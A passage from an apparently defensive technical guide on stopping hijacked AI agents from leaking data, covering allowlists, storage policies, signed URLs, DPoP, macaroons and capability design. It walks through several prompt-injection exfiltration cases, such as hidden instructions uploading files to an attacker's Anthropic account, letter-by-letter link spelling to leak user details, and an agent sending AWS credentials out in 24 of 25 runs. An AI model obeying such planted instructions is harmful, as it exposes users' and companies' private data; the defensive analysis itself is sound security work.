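The agent's machine sends its traffic through a proxy, a program that compares each request's destination with the list. This protection worked in every run of Lan and colleagues' experiment because it doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes a February 2026 internal exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup work, but one step told the agent to send the machine's AWS credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the user, nothing about it looked like an injection. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment would have worked, such as blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials out of reach. A thief could use the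 stolen credentials to create signed links to every file those credentials give access to.

How much an allowlist hinders an agent depends on the agent's job. An assistant that researches suppliers on the open web would be nearly useless with one, while the contracts assistant needs only the document suite and the storage service. A strict limit can also save users work. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for permission 84% less often once it ran in a sandbox (a closed-off environment) with network access off by default, because fewer of its actions could do harm.

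But a list of only those two services wouldn't stop the theft described earlier, in which the attacker receives a share link to the contracts folder inside an image's address. The proxy lets the assistant create the link because that request goes to the document suite. The link then reaches the attacker when the browser loads the image, and the agent's list doesn't apply to the browser.

Some of an agent's tools may also bypass the allowlist. Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* points out that web search and web fetch in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, are exempt from its network controls. The exemption is documented, but an administrator could easily miss it. Administrators should test an allowlist by asking the agent to open an unlisted page with each of its tools.

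### Uploads to an attacker's account on a permitted domain

An allowlist also fails when the attacker is a customer of a service on the list. Many providers serve all their customers from one domain, and the proxy can read only the domain.

Johann Rehberger found this problem in Claude in October 2025 and described it in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*. Claude could run code in a sandbox whose default list of allowed sites was meant to cover only those that supply software packages. The list also included api.anthropic.com, the address programs use to send requests to Anthropic. The Files API at that address stores uploaded files in the Anthropic account whose key is sent with the request. Rehberger hid instructions and a key to his own account in a document, and Claude uploaded the user's data to that account.

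Each upload could carry up to 30 MB, so a gigabyte of contracts would take 34 uploads, compared with about 889,000 requests if the agent had to write the files into URLs.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 25 October. Anthropic closed the report within an hour, calling the flaw a model safety issue outside the scope of its programme for security flaws. Five days later it said that such flaws were in scope and that it had closed the report by mistake.

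The flaw was still there when Anthropic released Cowork in January 2026. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* described the same attack on Cowork. The user had connected a folder of property documents and uploaded a Word file with instructions hidden in tiny white text. Cowork sent a loan estimate containing partial social security numbers to the attacker's account without asking for approval. That test used Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but the stronger Opus 4.5 leaked customer records in a separate test.

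*Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026) reported the same route from ordinary Claude chats that March. The attacker could take data from earlier conversations, so the user didn't need to connect any tools.

Anthropic has since fixed the flaw in Cowork. Each Cowork session runs in a virtual machine (a simulated computer), and a proxy inside it now passes requests to Anthropic only if they carry the token issued to that machine. Requests that use an attacker's key are therefore rejected. Rehberger had suggested a similar restriction in October. The check has to happen inside the virtual machine because, on Anthropic's servers, Cowork requests are indistinguishable from any other customer's. The check has little effect on users, although they presumably can't use a second Anthropic account from inside Cowork.

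Anthropic now recommends treating each entry on an allowlist as a "capability grant", meaning permission to use every function the domain offers. By that standard, a company that permits Amazon S3's domain has permitted uploads to any S3 customer's bucket.

Willison gives two more examples in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*. The email app Superhuman let its AI assistant display images from docs.google.com, which also hosts Google Forms, and a form can record data included in a web address. An email containing injected instructions made the assistant send the contents of dozens of other emails to an attacker's form. Google's coding tool Antigravity included webhook.site in its default list of allowed sites, and anyone can set up an address there and read the requests sent to it.

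Administrators can easily make the same mistake. Agentforce Coworker, an assistant from the business software company Salesforce, removes web addresses from its answers by default. To let it use Google Drive files, Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* suggests trusting docs.google.com, the domain through which data leaked from Superhuman. Coworker doesn't necessarily have the same flaw, because Salesforce controls images separately from links. PromptArmor's *One Key Way Salesforce Mitigates AI Risk* advises administrators to block images unless they need them, and to avoid broad patterns that allow sites where anyone can post content.

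### ForcedLeak and other domains that only looked safe

A trusted domain can also change owners. In July 2025, the security company Noma reported a flaw called ForcedLeak in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents that work with customer records. The flaw scored 9.4 out of 10 for severity, according to The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025).

Many companies have a web form where potential customers leave their details, and Salesforce stores each entry as a "lead". Noma put hidden instructions in the form's description field. When an employee asked the agent about the lead, the agent also followed those instructions. It collected other leads' details and put them in the address of an image.

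Salesforce had defended against this with a content security policy, a website's list of the domains from which browsers may load its images. But Willison explains that the list still included a domain whose registration had expired. Noma bought the domain for about $5, and employees' browsers sent the customer data to it.

Salesforce took back the domain and corrected the list. It also began checking addresses in its agents' output against a list of trusted URLs. This check is more important because it limits the agent as well as the browser. But it may remove links that employees need, such as links to the company's own help articles, until an administrator adds them to the trusted list.

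Microsoft's *Control image rendering and embedded URLs* describes a blunter option for agents built with Copilot Studio. An administrator can turn off images and clickable links in the agents' answers. At the firm with the contracts assistant, this would have stopped the image from carrying the link to the attacker, but staff could no longer click through to the contracts the assistant mentions.

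An allowlist can also fail when the software checks addresses incorrectly. Sonatype's *CVE-2026-24052* describes an error in Claude Code, which checked only whether an address began with a trusted name. The owner of example.com could therefore create modelcontextprotocol.io.example.com, and Claude Code would treat it as the trusted site modelcontextprotocol.io. Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.111.

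Redirects cause a similar problem. OpenAI warns that a link can start on a trusted site and immediately forward the visitor elsewhere. Luz found such a redirect on Anthropic's claude.com, which sent visitors to any address written after a certain path. Luz used it to make a search advertisement look trustworthy, but it could also have bypassed a proxy that checked only the first address.

An administrator should therefore record why each domain is on the list, who owns it, and whether outsiders can have accounts or store data there. The proxy should compare the whole hostname and check again after every redirect. Someone has to review the list regularly, since Salesforce's entry was presumably harmless when the company added it.

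### OpenAI's check on web addresses

An agent that has to use the open web can't be limited to a short list of sites, so OpenAI and Anthropic instead restrict which exact URLs their models may open.

OpenAI limits outbound traffic by having ChatGPT check a public web index before it opens an address automatically. The crawler that builds the index has no access to users' conversations. OpenAI considered using a list of well-known sites but decided it would produce too many warnings, and people might get used to clicking through them without thinking.

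According to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, when ChatGPT warns the user about an address, it shows what information opening the address would send and asks for confirmation. The same check covers OpenAI's Atlas browser and Deep Research.

The check makes some ordinary browsing slower. A search for cars in London may produce a URL that includes the user's city, and ChatGPT may ask the user to approve that URL. Some website owners ask OpenAI not to index their sites, and OpenAI says that ChatGPT asks users to confirm every link to those sites.

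Some data can still get through. In Embrace The Red, Rehberger explains that an attacker could use pages already in the index, with one page standing for each letter and digit. The agent would spell out a secret by opening them in order. With 36 pages, each visit conveys about 5.17 bits. With 4,096 pages, it conveys 12. For a share link with a 128-bit secret, this gives:

```
36 pages:     128 bits / 5.17 bits per visit = 24.8, so 25 visits
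4,096 pages:  128 bits / 12 bits per visit   = 10.7, so 11 visits
```

Rehberger suggests preventing the agent from opening the same page twice in a session. That would make the attack harder, although an attacker with enough indexed pages wouldn't need to repeat any. He also warns that some of OpenAI's developers may not know about the check or may forget to use it. An earlier version of the check was missing from the ChatGPT apps for Macs and iPhones.

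### Anthropic's fetch rule and the hole that Ayush Paul found

Anthropic's fetch tool doesn't let Claude open addresses that Claude has composed itself. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, an address must already have appeared in a user's message, in the result of a tool that the developer runs, or in an earlier search or fetch. An injected instruction to add private data to the end of an attacker's address therefore fails, even if the model tries to follow it.

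The weakness was the permission to open addresses found on pages that Claude had already fetched. An attacker controls the links on their own page, so they can offer one for every piece of data they might want. Willison (2026) reported in July how Ayush Paul had done this. Paul's site claimed that AI assistants had to identify their users before entering, and it offered an alphabetical directory. Claude chose the link for the first letter of its user's name, then received a page with links for the second letter, and so on. The sequence of links it opened spelled out the user's details, even though Claude never composed an address itself. The site showed this content only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person checking the site would have seen nothing odd.

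Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally and didn't pay Paul a reward. It fixed the problem by stopping the tool from opening links found on the pages it fetches. Claude can still open addresses that the user supplies or that its search tool returns.

This makes Claude less useful for some research. If a user asks it to read an online manual, Claude can open the contents page, but it can open a linked chapter only if the search tool finds it or the user pastes in its address. Willison's account concerns the Claude chat app, so a company that uses the fetch tool in its own software should test whether Claude can open links from fetched pages there.

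Developers can also limit the number of fetches, which is unlimited by default. A limit of five would prevent an agent from spelling out a 22-character secret one character per fetch, but it would also cut short any research task that needs more than five pages. Developers can also restrict the tool to certain domains. Willison calls this a much stronger protection, provided that none of those domains can pass data to an attacker, which is hard to guarantee.

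Anthropic's rule is weaker in programs that mix outside text with the user's own words. For example, if a support program pastes a customer's email into its message to Claude, any URL in that email counts as one the user provided. Willison raised this concern when the tool appeared in September 2025. Anthropic recommends using the tool only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive.

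### A storage policy that checks where the download comes from

Even if they worked perfectly, these fetch rules wouldn't stop an agent from posting a share link in a public comment. But an outsider who follows the link still has to download the file from the storage service, which can deny the request.

On AWS, an administrator can attach the policy below to the S3 bucket that holds the firm's scanned contracts. It blocks downloads unless the request comes from the office network or the private cloud network where the assistant runs.

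```
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Sid": "DenyDownloadsFromOtherNetworks",
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Principal": "*",
    "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:GetObjectVersion"],
    "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-contracts/*",
    "Condition": {
      "NotIpAddress": {"aws:SourceIp": "203.0.113.0/24"},
      "StringNotEquals": {"aws:SourceVpc": "vpc-1a2b3c4d"}
    }
  }]
}
```

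The two actions cover downloads of current files and earlier versions. The refusal applies only when both conditions are true, so a request from either network avoids it. S3 can recognise the cloud network only if the assistant's machine connects through a VPC endpoint, a private connection between that network and S3. A request that avoids the refusal still needs a valid signature from someone with permission to read the file.

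Suppose three people open the same signed URL before it expires:

| Who opens the link | Network address | On the office network? | On the cloud network? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employee in the office | 203.0.113.25 | Yes | No | S3 sends the contract |
| An outsider who found the link | 198.51.100.7 | No | No | S3 refuses |
| A lawyer at a partner firm | 192.0.2.40 | No | No | S3 refuses |

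S3 rejects the outsider's request even though the link has a valid signature, because a deny rule overrides any permission. If the firm has turned on logging, it will also see a failed download from an unfamiliar address, which may be the first sign that the link has leaked.

The firm wanted the lawyer to have the contract, but S3 can't distinguish the lawyer from a thief, because both hold the same link and both are outside the two networks. The firm could add the partner's network to the policy, but then anyone on that network could open any leaked link to the bucket, and the firm would have to update the list whenever the partner changed its internet provider. A small partner may not have a fixed IP address.

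A separate bucket for outgoing documents usually works better. It has no network rule and contains only files that an employee has decided to send out. The assistant must not have permission to write to it, because otherwise a hijacked assistant could copy the whole contracts folder there and sign links to the copies.

The policy also blocks employees who work from home or on a phone, unless their traffic goes through the office network. Some AWS services read files on a company's behalf from AWS's own addresses, and those requests will fail too unless the administrator adds an exception. It is sensible to try the policy on a test bucket first and open a link to a file in it from every place where people normally work.

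The policy doesn't restrict the assistant, which runs on a permitted network. A hijacked assistant could still download a contract and send the text elsewhere, so the firm also needs an allowlist for outbound traffic. The assistant shouldn't have permission to change the bucket's policy, because it could then remove the rule.

### Limit the age of signatures, or refuse signed URLs

If a network rule would block too many people, an administrator can shorten the time that links work. S3 can reject any request whose signature is older than a set age, whatever expiry the link's creator chose. A limit of 600,000 milliseconds makes links work for at most ten minutes instead of up to seven days. Programs that sign a request and send it immediately aren't affected.

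This rule must go in its own statement. If the administrator adds it to the conditions in the policy above, S3 will refuse a download only when the request comes from outside and its signature is old, so an outsider could still use a fresh link.

A ten-minute limit helps most with links that people find later in an old email, a log or a search engine. It does little against an attacker whose server receives the link and downloads the file within seconds. A link dated in the future would also work once that date arrived, because S3 counts its age from then. The limit also interferes with legitimate use. A link emailed before lunch will have expired by the time someone opens it after lunch, and someone whose large download breaks off after ten minutes will need a new link to resume.

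S3 can also refuse every request that has its signature in the URL, which blocks all presigned URLs to a bucket. This breaks programs that rely on them, as well as the download button in the S3 web console. Staff at the contracts firm open documents through the document suite, so the firm could block presigned URLs to its scanned originals with almost no disruption.

### Restrict access to one organisation

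A rule that accepts only identities from the company's own AWS organisation does not stop an outsider with a presigned URL, because S3 treats the request as coming from whoever signed the link, and the signer belongs to the company. The rule is still useful against an agent that tries to give someone else's AWS account access to the bucket.

The administrator can also block uploads to an attacker's bucket, the S3 version of the Files API problem, by limiting the private connection between the agent's network and S3 to buckets that the company's organisation owns. The upload then fails even if the attacker has supplied working credentials. This works only if the agent has no other route to S3. The rule also blocks legitimate downloads of files from suppliers' buckets, public datasets and some AWS software updates, so the administrator has to list exceptions.

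A data perimeter combines these restrictions so that only trusted identities on expected networks can reach a company's data, and the company's machines can send data only to storage it trusts. Google Cloud offers a ready-made version called a service perimeter. An administrator chooses which projects go inside it, and Google refuses requests that cross the perimeter, even those with valid credentials. That should include requests made with signed URLs from outside, but it's worth testing this with a harmless file. The perimeter can also stop an agent from copying data to a bucket outside it.

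Service perimeters can interrupt a lot of ordinary work, such as data transfers between departments, suppliers' tools, and employees' use of the Google Cloud website from home. Google therefore provides a dry-run mode, which logs the requests the perimeter would block but doesn't block them. An administrator can run it for a few weeks and add exceptions before turning the perimeter on.

### Turn off Azure's account-key signatures

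Azure can also restrict a storage account to chosen networks, and the restriction applies to shared access signatures (SAS). A separate setting rejects anything signed with the account key, which disables every account SAS and service SAS but leaves user delegation SAS links working.

The link behind Microsoft's 38-terabyte leak was an account SAS, so this setting would have blocked it. The researchers would have needed another way to publish their image-recognition models, such as a separate storage account containing only those files.

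Disabling account-key access mainly disrupts older programs. A backup job or script that signs in with the key will stop working until someone rewrites it to log in through Entra. Before changing the setting, the administrator should check the storage logs for requests that still use the key. The agent shouldn't have permission to change the setting back.

### Block public access and external share links

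AWS, Azure and Google Cloud can each block public access to stored files across many buckets or accounts at once. An agent then cannot expose files by making a single bucket public unless it can also remove the wider block. Signed URLs still work, because the cloud provider treats a signed request as coming from an authorised user. The block also prevents a company from hosting a public website or downloads directly from the protected storage, so the company should keep those files in a separate account.

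GitHub offers companies accounts that the employer manages and that can't create public repositories. These would address the main problem in PixelLeak, where most of the repositories were under employees' own accounts, as long as agents can't access employees' other accounts. Developers would need a separate account to contribute to open-source projects.

A Microsoft 365 administrator can stop everyone in an organisation from creating open links, which work without a login, or block all sharing with outsiders. Google Workspace has similar settings. If the firm applied the stricter ban, the contracts assistant could still send links to colleagues, but a stranger who found one would reach a login page.

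A complete ban on external sharing is easy to enforce but stops a lot of useful work. A sales team couldn't send a proposal to a client, and an auditor couldn't open the financial records. Some employees would probably turn to personal accounts or file-drop sites, which the company can't monitor. In Microsoft 365, an individual site can have stricter rules than the organisation but not looser ones, so the company could ban external sharing only on the site that holds its contracts and leave it on for the sales team. A ban may also disable links already in use, so the administrator should look for those first and warn the people who depend on them.

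A ban on external share links would probably not have stopped PromptArmor's attack on Copilot Cowork. The stolen links were preauthenticated download URLs, which the sharing function doesn't create. An administrator who has banned external sharing should also test one of these URLs by opening it from an outside network as soon as the agent receives it.

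## Replace open links with access tied to a recipient

A ban on external sharing protects the contracts, but it stops the firm from sending one to the lawyer at the partner firm. A milder option is to let the agent share the contract so that an outsider who finds the link gets little or nothing.

### From short expiry to tokens tied to a key

The mildest restriction is a short expiry, after which old copies of the lawyer's link stop working, but it doesn't stop an attacker who uses the link immediately. Tennison recommends that the server return "410 Gone" or "404 Not Found" for an expired link. To return "410 Gone", the server must keep a record of old addresses, which also prevents it from assigning an old address to a new file.

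A single-use link stops working once someone has opened it. If a thief opens it first, the lawyer finds a dead link and may report it, so the firm might notice the theft. But it's easy to use up the link by accident. Hoffman-Andrews (2014), of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told W3C that people who receive a capability URL commonly click it to check that it works. An employee who did this before forwarding the link would leave the lawyer with a dead one, and a messaging app could also use up the link by fetching a preview. The service can avoid this by showing a page with a download button and cancelling the link only when someone presses the button.

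The service can also ask for a code that it sends separately, perhaps by text message. A six-digit code has a million possibilities, so if the service allows five attempts, someone who has only the link has a 0.0005% chance of guessing the code. The service has to send the code straight to the recipient, because if the agent receives it and puts it in the same email as the link, anyone who reads the email has both.

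Sharing with a named account is stricter still. The owner adds the lawyer to the contract's access list, and the link only identifies the file. Copies of the link in browser histories and logs then do little harm, because a stranger who opens one reaches a login page. However, the lawyer needs an account, or at least a mailbox where the service can send a login code. The lawyer also has to ask the company before a colleague can open the file, whereas with a bearer URL they could just forward the link.

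After the lawyer logs in, the browser usually holds a cookie that works for anyone who copies it. A sender-constrained token instead works only for software that proves it holds a particular cryptographic key.

| Restriction | Can an outsider use a copy found a week later? | Can an attacker use a copy within seconds? | What the recipient needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour expiry | No | Yes | To open the link in time |
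| Single use | Only if nobody has opened it | Yes, if the attacker is first | Nothing extra |
| Separate code | Not without the code | Not without the code | A phone or second mailbox |
| Named account | No | No | An account or a login code |
| Sender-constrained token | No | No | Software that holds the right key |

For most documents that an agent sends to people, restricting access to named accounts is the best choice. It stops almost everyone who finds a stray copy of the link, and the main document suites already offer it.

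### How DPoP makes a stolen token useless

A token is a piece of text that software sends with its requests to show what it is allowed to do. Agents often get tokens through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. An ordinary OAuth token works for anyone who has it, just as a bearer URL does.

Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, define a way to tie the token to a key. The standard is also known as RFC 9449. For an agent that fetches a contract, it works like this:

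1. The agent's software creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and may show the public key to anyone.
2. It asks the login server for a token and attaches a "proof". This short message contains the public key, the method and address of the request, the time, and an identifier that the software has not used before. The software signs the message with the private key.
3. The login server checks the signature and issues a token tied to the public key, for example by putting a hash of the key in the token.
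4. To fetch the contract, the software sends the token with a new proof. This one covers the new request and also includes a hash of the token.
5. The document service checks that the signature is valid, that the key in the proof matches the token, and that the method, address, time and token hash are right. If any check fails, it refuses the request.

A thief who copies only the token can't produce the proof. A thief who also copies a proof can use it only for the same method and address, until the service considers it too old. The service can also reject a proof whose identifier it has already seen. Without that check, a proof stolen from one search would also work for a different search at the same address, because the signed address leaves out everything after the question mark.

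DPoP doesn't protect against hostile instructions inside the program that holds the key. Malicious code in a web page can make the browser sign anything, a threat that Fett and colleagues treat as out of scope. A hijacked agent poses much the same threat. The malicious code could also prepare proofs dated in the future and send them to an attacker with the token, much as a signer can post-date an S3 link. The server can prevent this by requiring each proof to include an unpredictable value that it recently issued.

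An agent with a command line may be able to read the private key from a file and send it out with the token. The key should be kept in protected storage that signs messages without revealing the key, or in a separate program that the agent can't inspect. An administrator should also copy a test token to another machine and try it there without a proof, because a service that doesn't support DPoP will probably accept it as an ordinary bearer token.

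### Mutual TLS, and why links can't readily use either method

Mutual TLS ties the token to a certificate instead. In an ordinary secure connection, only the website presents a certificate. With mutual TLS, the client also presents one and proves that it holds the matching private key. Campbell, Bradley and colleagues describe how the login server associates a hash of the client's certificate with the token in *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (RFC 8705). The document service compares that hash with the certificate on the current connection and returns an error if they differ. A thief who copies only the token can't use it, because connecting with the right certificate requires the private key.

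The client can make its own certificate, so a company doesn't have to buy one for every agent. When the certificate is replaced, the tokens tied to it stop working and the agent has to request new ones. If a load balancer (a machine that distributes incoming requests) handles the secure connections, it has to pass the certificate details securely to the document service.

Neither method suits a link in an email. When the lawyer clicks one, the browser requests the address and sends any cookies it has for that site, but it doesn't create a DPoP proof. A script could create one, but only after a page had loaded, and the service would still have to verify that the key in the browser belonged to the lawyer. In practice the lawyer would log in first, which amounts to sharing with a named account. Mutual TLS is even more awkward, because browsers typically show what Campbell and colleagues call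 an "intrusive certificate selection interface", and most people have no certificate to select.

These standards are therefore more useful for protecting the agent's own credentials than the links it sends. They don't stop an agent with a perfectly protected token from asking the document suite for an open share link that works for anyone.

### Macaroons: restrictions that a holder can add but not remove

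A macaroon is a token whose holder can narrow the access it grants without contacting the service that issued it. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, most of them from Google, proposed the design in *Macaroons* (2014). Unlike a DPoP proof, a macaroon can be part of a web address.

Suppose the document service issues a macaroon for reading one contract. The firm's software then adds a deadline and the lawyer's account before sending it. Each step uses HMAC, the function behind S3 signatures, with the previous result as the key:

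```
s0 = HMAC(root key, "macaroon 8841")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "read contract-17.pdf")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "until 17:00 on 7 December 2026")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "only for lawyer@partner.example")
```

Only the document service has the root key. The firm's software receives the first two lines of text and s1, which is all it needs to calculate s2 and s3. The lawyer receives all four lines of text and s3, but not s1 or s2.

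A thief who deletes the link's last line needs the signature s2, but has only s3, and it isn't feasible to reverse HMAC to get s2. If the thief changes 17:00 to 23:00, the service recalculates the signature from its root key, finds a mismatch and refuses the request. Adding a line that reads "until 23:00" doesn't extend access past 17:00, because the service requires every restriction to hold. The thief also has to log in as the lawyer. The holder of an S3 presigned URL can't add restrictions in this way.

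The lawyer may have no account with the document service. Birgisson and colleagues' main innovation was to let another service check a restriction. The firm's software creates a new key and puts two encrypted copies of it in the macaroon, one for the partner firm's login service and one for the document service. When the lawyer opens the link, the login service checks the lawyer's identity and uses its copy of the key to sign a second macaroon, which might last only a few minutes. The document service accepts the first macaroon only together with the second. The document service needs no direct relationship with the login service and doesn't receive the lawyer's name.

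A macaroon that doesn't restrict who may use it is still a bearer token, so a thief could use the s2 version until 17:00. The original macaroon also keeps working after someone makes a narrower copy, so if the agent holds one for the whole contracts folder, a hijacked agent can send that instead. Other software therefore has to add the restrictions before the agent receives the token.

Madden (2024) notes in a set of slides that macaroons have no formal standard, which is a practical reason to hesitate before using them. Madden also shows that a macaroon can carry OAuth's usual fields as restrictions, including the one that names a cryptographic key. A holder could therefore turn a bearer macaroon into a sender-constrained one.

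### Narrower tokens for agents

Agents have revived interest in this design because one agent often passes part of a task to another. *AIP* (2026), a proposal for agent identities, points out that under ordinary OAuth only the authorization server can narrow what a token allows. It also reports that Google DeepMind researchers have proposed macaroon-based tokens for delegation between agents.

In *CAPMAS*, Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher (2026) built such a system. When a user asks for, say, the salary of a project's lead, a small text-matching model first selects the permissions that the question seems to need. The system puts these permissions in a macaroon, a token that each agent can narrow further before passing it on. Narrowing a token this way was about 30 times faster than exchanging it at a central server.

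The selection step matters more for data leaks, because a macaroon can't determine which permissions a task needs. Veski and colleagues report that their model chose exactly the right permissions for over 90% of requests, from a catalogue of more than 3,100 operations. In the rest, the agent presumably lacked something it needed. The system also removed 99.5% of the unnecessary permissions an agent would have had with all of its user's rights. For a user with 3,000 unnecessary permissions, about 15 would remain, and it would be worth checking that none of them lets the agent create links.

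*AgentCap* (2026) uses signed tokens that name an agent, an action and a resource. They also have an expiry time and a budget of calls. When one agent delegates to another, the new token has to satisfy these rules:

```
new action    = old action
new resource  = old resource
new budget   <= old budget
new expiry   <= old expiry
new depth    <  old depth
```

Depth is how many more times agents may pass the permission on. With a budget of one call to create a link to contract 17, a hijacked assistant could make only one link, and only to that contract. The definition has no separate field for who may open the link, so a company would have to add that restriction itself.

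*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) tested a similar idea with a checking program of about 160 lines that ties each token to one agent and examines every tool call outside the model. The program blocked all four attacks that succeeded without it, including token theft and an attempt to gain extra permissions. The researchers built these scenarios themselves, so the result shows that the checks work as designed, but not how often they would stop real attackers. A hijacked agent could still do whatever its own narrowed token allowed.

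### The confused deputy

The case for narrow permissions is much older than AI agents. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, which rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, a program that prepares other programs to run, could write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. The same folder held the company's billing file. A user who had no permission to write to that file asked the compiler to save debugging output to it. The compiler did have permission, so it overwrote the billing records.

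Hardy's explanation is that the compiler had both its own authority and its user's, and no way to specify which one to use. His solution was a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The compiler would have one for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. The user couldn't have supplied a capability for the billing file without already having access to it.

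*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies this to an agent that a user has asked to summarise invoices. One email contains an instruction to make a payment. The agent passes the instruction to a finance agent without mentioning that its own task was read-only, and the payment service makes the payment because the credentials are valid. The service can check who is making the request, but it has no way to detect that the request came from an email.

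*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy as an agent that opens something its logged-in user may not open, such as a salary database. Running the agent with only the user's permissions prevents this kind of access, but the definition is too narrow to cover stolen links. The contracts would still be exposed, because the user is allowed to read them even though the outsider who wrote the hidden instructions isn't. DPoP doesn't protect them either. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) notes more generally that proving possession of a key doesn't connect the use of a permission to the request that led to it.

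### The dispute over capability URLs

Noah Mendelsohn raised the main objection to capability URLs in June 2014, in comments on W3C's draft advice. He wrote that the web "is not in general designed to preserve such URL secrecy" and considered it a mistake to encourage their use. He worried that browsers, proxies and logging software would come under pressure to keep URLs confidential, although no standard required it. He contrasted URLs, which are just text, with references to open files in Unix, where the operating system controls how programs obtain them.

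Meijer (2014) replied that designers can fix many of the leaks, for example by putting the secret after a # sign. He regarded the problems with passwords, cookies and access lists as more fundamental, but conceded that a secret in text is significantly less secure than a capability that the system controls. Rees (2014) thought the argument was pointless because W3C had already reached a stalemate over it in 2009 and 2010 and "the ship has sailed". He wrote that advice against secret addresses would have no effect, but that an explanation of their risks might. The spread of share links since then supports his prediction about the advice.

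*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003), the best-known defence of capabilities, rejects the claims that capabilities inevitably spread out of control and that nobody can revoke them. In the systems it defends, Alice can give Bob access to a file only if she already has a connection to Bob. She can also give him access through an intermediary and later tell the intermediary to stop. But the paper accepts that both criticisms are true of capabilities that work like copyable keys, which people can give to anyone. Bearer URLs are much closer to those keys than to the capabilities the paper defends.

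In a reply on a cryptography mailing list, Frantz (2015) quotes a related complaint from Jerry Leichter that the paper "cheats a bit" by answering criticisms with extensions to the original model. That seems harsh, since the paper sets out its different models clearly, but a reader shouldn't apply its conclusions to web links. Share links do have one of the advantages it describes, because the document suite acts as the intermediary and can switch a link off.

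### Both arguments applied to the contracts assistant

Suppose a user asks the contracts assistant to send contract 17 to the lawyer, and a hidden instruction in that contract asks for a link to the whole folder of a thousand contracts. If the assistant has all the user's sharing rights, it can expose the whole folder, but if it has permission to share only contract 17, it can expose only that contract. The defenders of capabilities are right that the agent should hold only the permission its task requires.

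Suppose there is no attack, and the assistant emails the lawyer an open link to contract 17. The link is as narrow as it could be, but anyone who finds a copy can read the contract, so Mendelsohn's objection applies fully. The sensible design is to give the agent a narrow permission to share and have it share the contract with the lawyer's account instead of creating an open link.

Narrow permissions are harder to arrange for searching than for sharing. The assistant can't find the right contract unless it can read many of them, and an attacker may influence which one it selects. Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) proved a version of this limit for a small programming language in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. Capabilities stop attackers from naming a file they may not use, but don't stop every attack in which the attacker influences what a program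 does with its own permissions. Rajani and colleagues found restrictions under which capabilities would be enough, but these made the language useless for almost all practical purposes. Their alternative was to track where each value came from, so that a program can detect when an outsider has influenced an action.

The recipient's name is one such value. If the assistant follows the hidden instruction to send contract 17 to "outside counsel" at the attacker's address, the document suite will share it with the attacker's account, and the attacker will log in normally. A macaroon would list the attacker as the permitted reader, and a sender-constrained token would work with the attacker's key. Tying access to a recipient protects the contract from everyone except the person the agent chose, so the company also has to control who chooses the recipient.

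## Decide when the agent may share, and who approves

The contracts assistant needs to read contracts and send some of them to outsiders, so a company has to decide which sharing requests the agent may carry out alone. Computer scientists were studying a version of this problem decades before AI agents existed.

### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could let someone else's program work on private data without letting the program pass the data on. Access rules can keep the program away from the customer's other files, but it has to read the data it works on and could secretly send that data to the program's owner. Lampson noted that a leak generally leaves no sign, unlike bad work, which shows up in wrong answers.

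"A Note on the Confinement Problem" lists ways a program could leak data, including one that closely resembles a share link. The program creates a temporary file, which is normal, and gives the program's owner access to it. A program could also send its owner a message, hide information in the bill for its services, or slow the computer down in a pattern that another program can detect.

Lampson proposed three rules. Total isolation forbids the confined program from calling any other program, which he considered impractical. Transitivity allows it to call another program only if the customer trusts that program or confines it too. Masking requires that the customer decide what goes into each channel the program may use, such as the bill. For the contracts assistant, masking would mean the user, or software acting for the user, chooses the file and the recipient.

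Lampson worried about programs with dishonest owners. An agent can follow instructions from a stranger's document even if its maker is honest.

### Remove the sharing power after exposure

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, propose that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action that could do harm. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language models can be reliably safe, so they limit what the agent can do instead of trying to make it resist every attack.

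A company could use a small program outside the model to apply the rule to links. Once the agent opens anything an outsider could have written, the program blocks every request to create a link until the user starts a new session.

This prevents leaks caused by hidden instructions but not accidental ones. To prevent those too, the program would have to block the agent from sharing once it has read private data. The contracts assistant reads private data in almost every task, so it could hardly ever share anything. A more practical version would let it keep sharing with people who can already open the file.

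Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, measured the cost of a similar rule. They used AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings, and an agent running GPT-4o. The rule blocked most consequential actions once the agent had read untrusted data. No real attack succeeded, but the agent completed far fewer tasks in three of the settings:

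| Setting | No rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% |

Travel was unaffected because the rule still allowed many of its tools after exposure, provided that no private data went to the wrong people.

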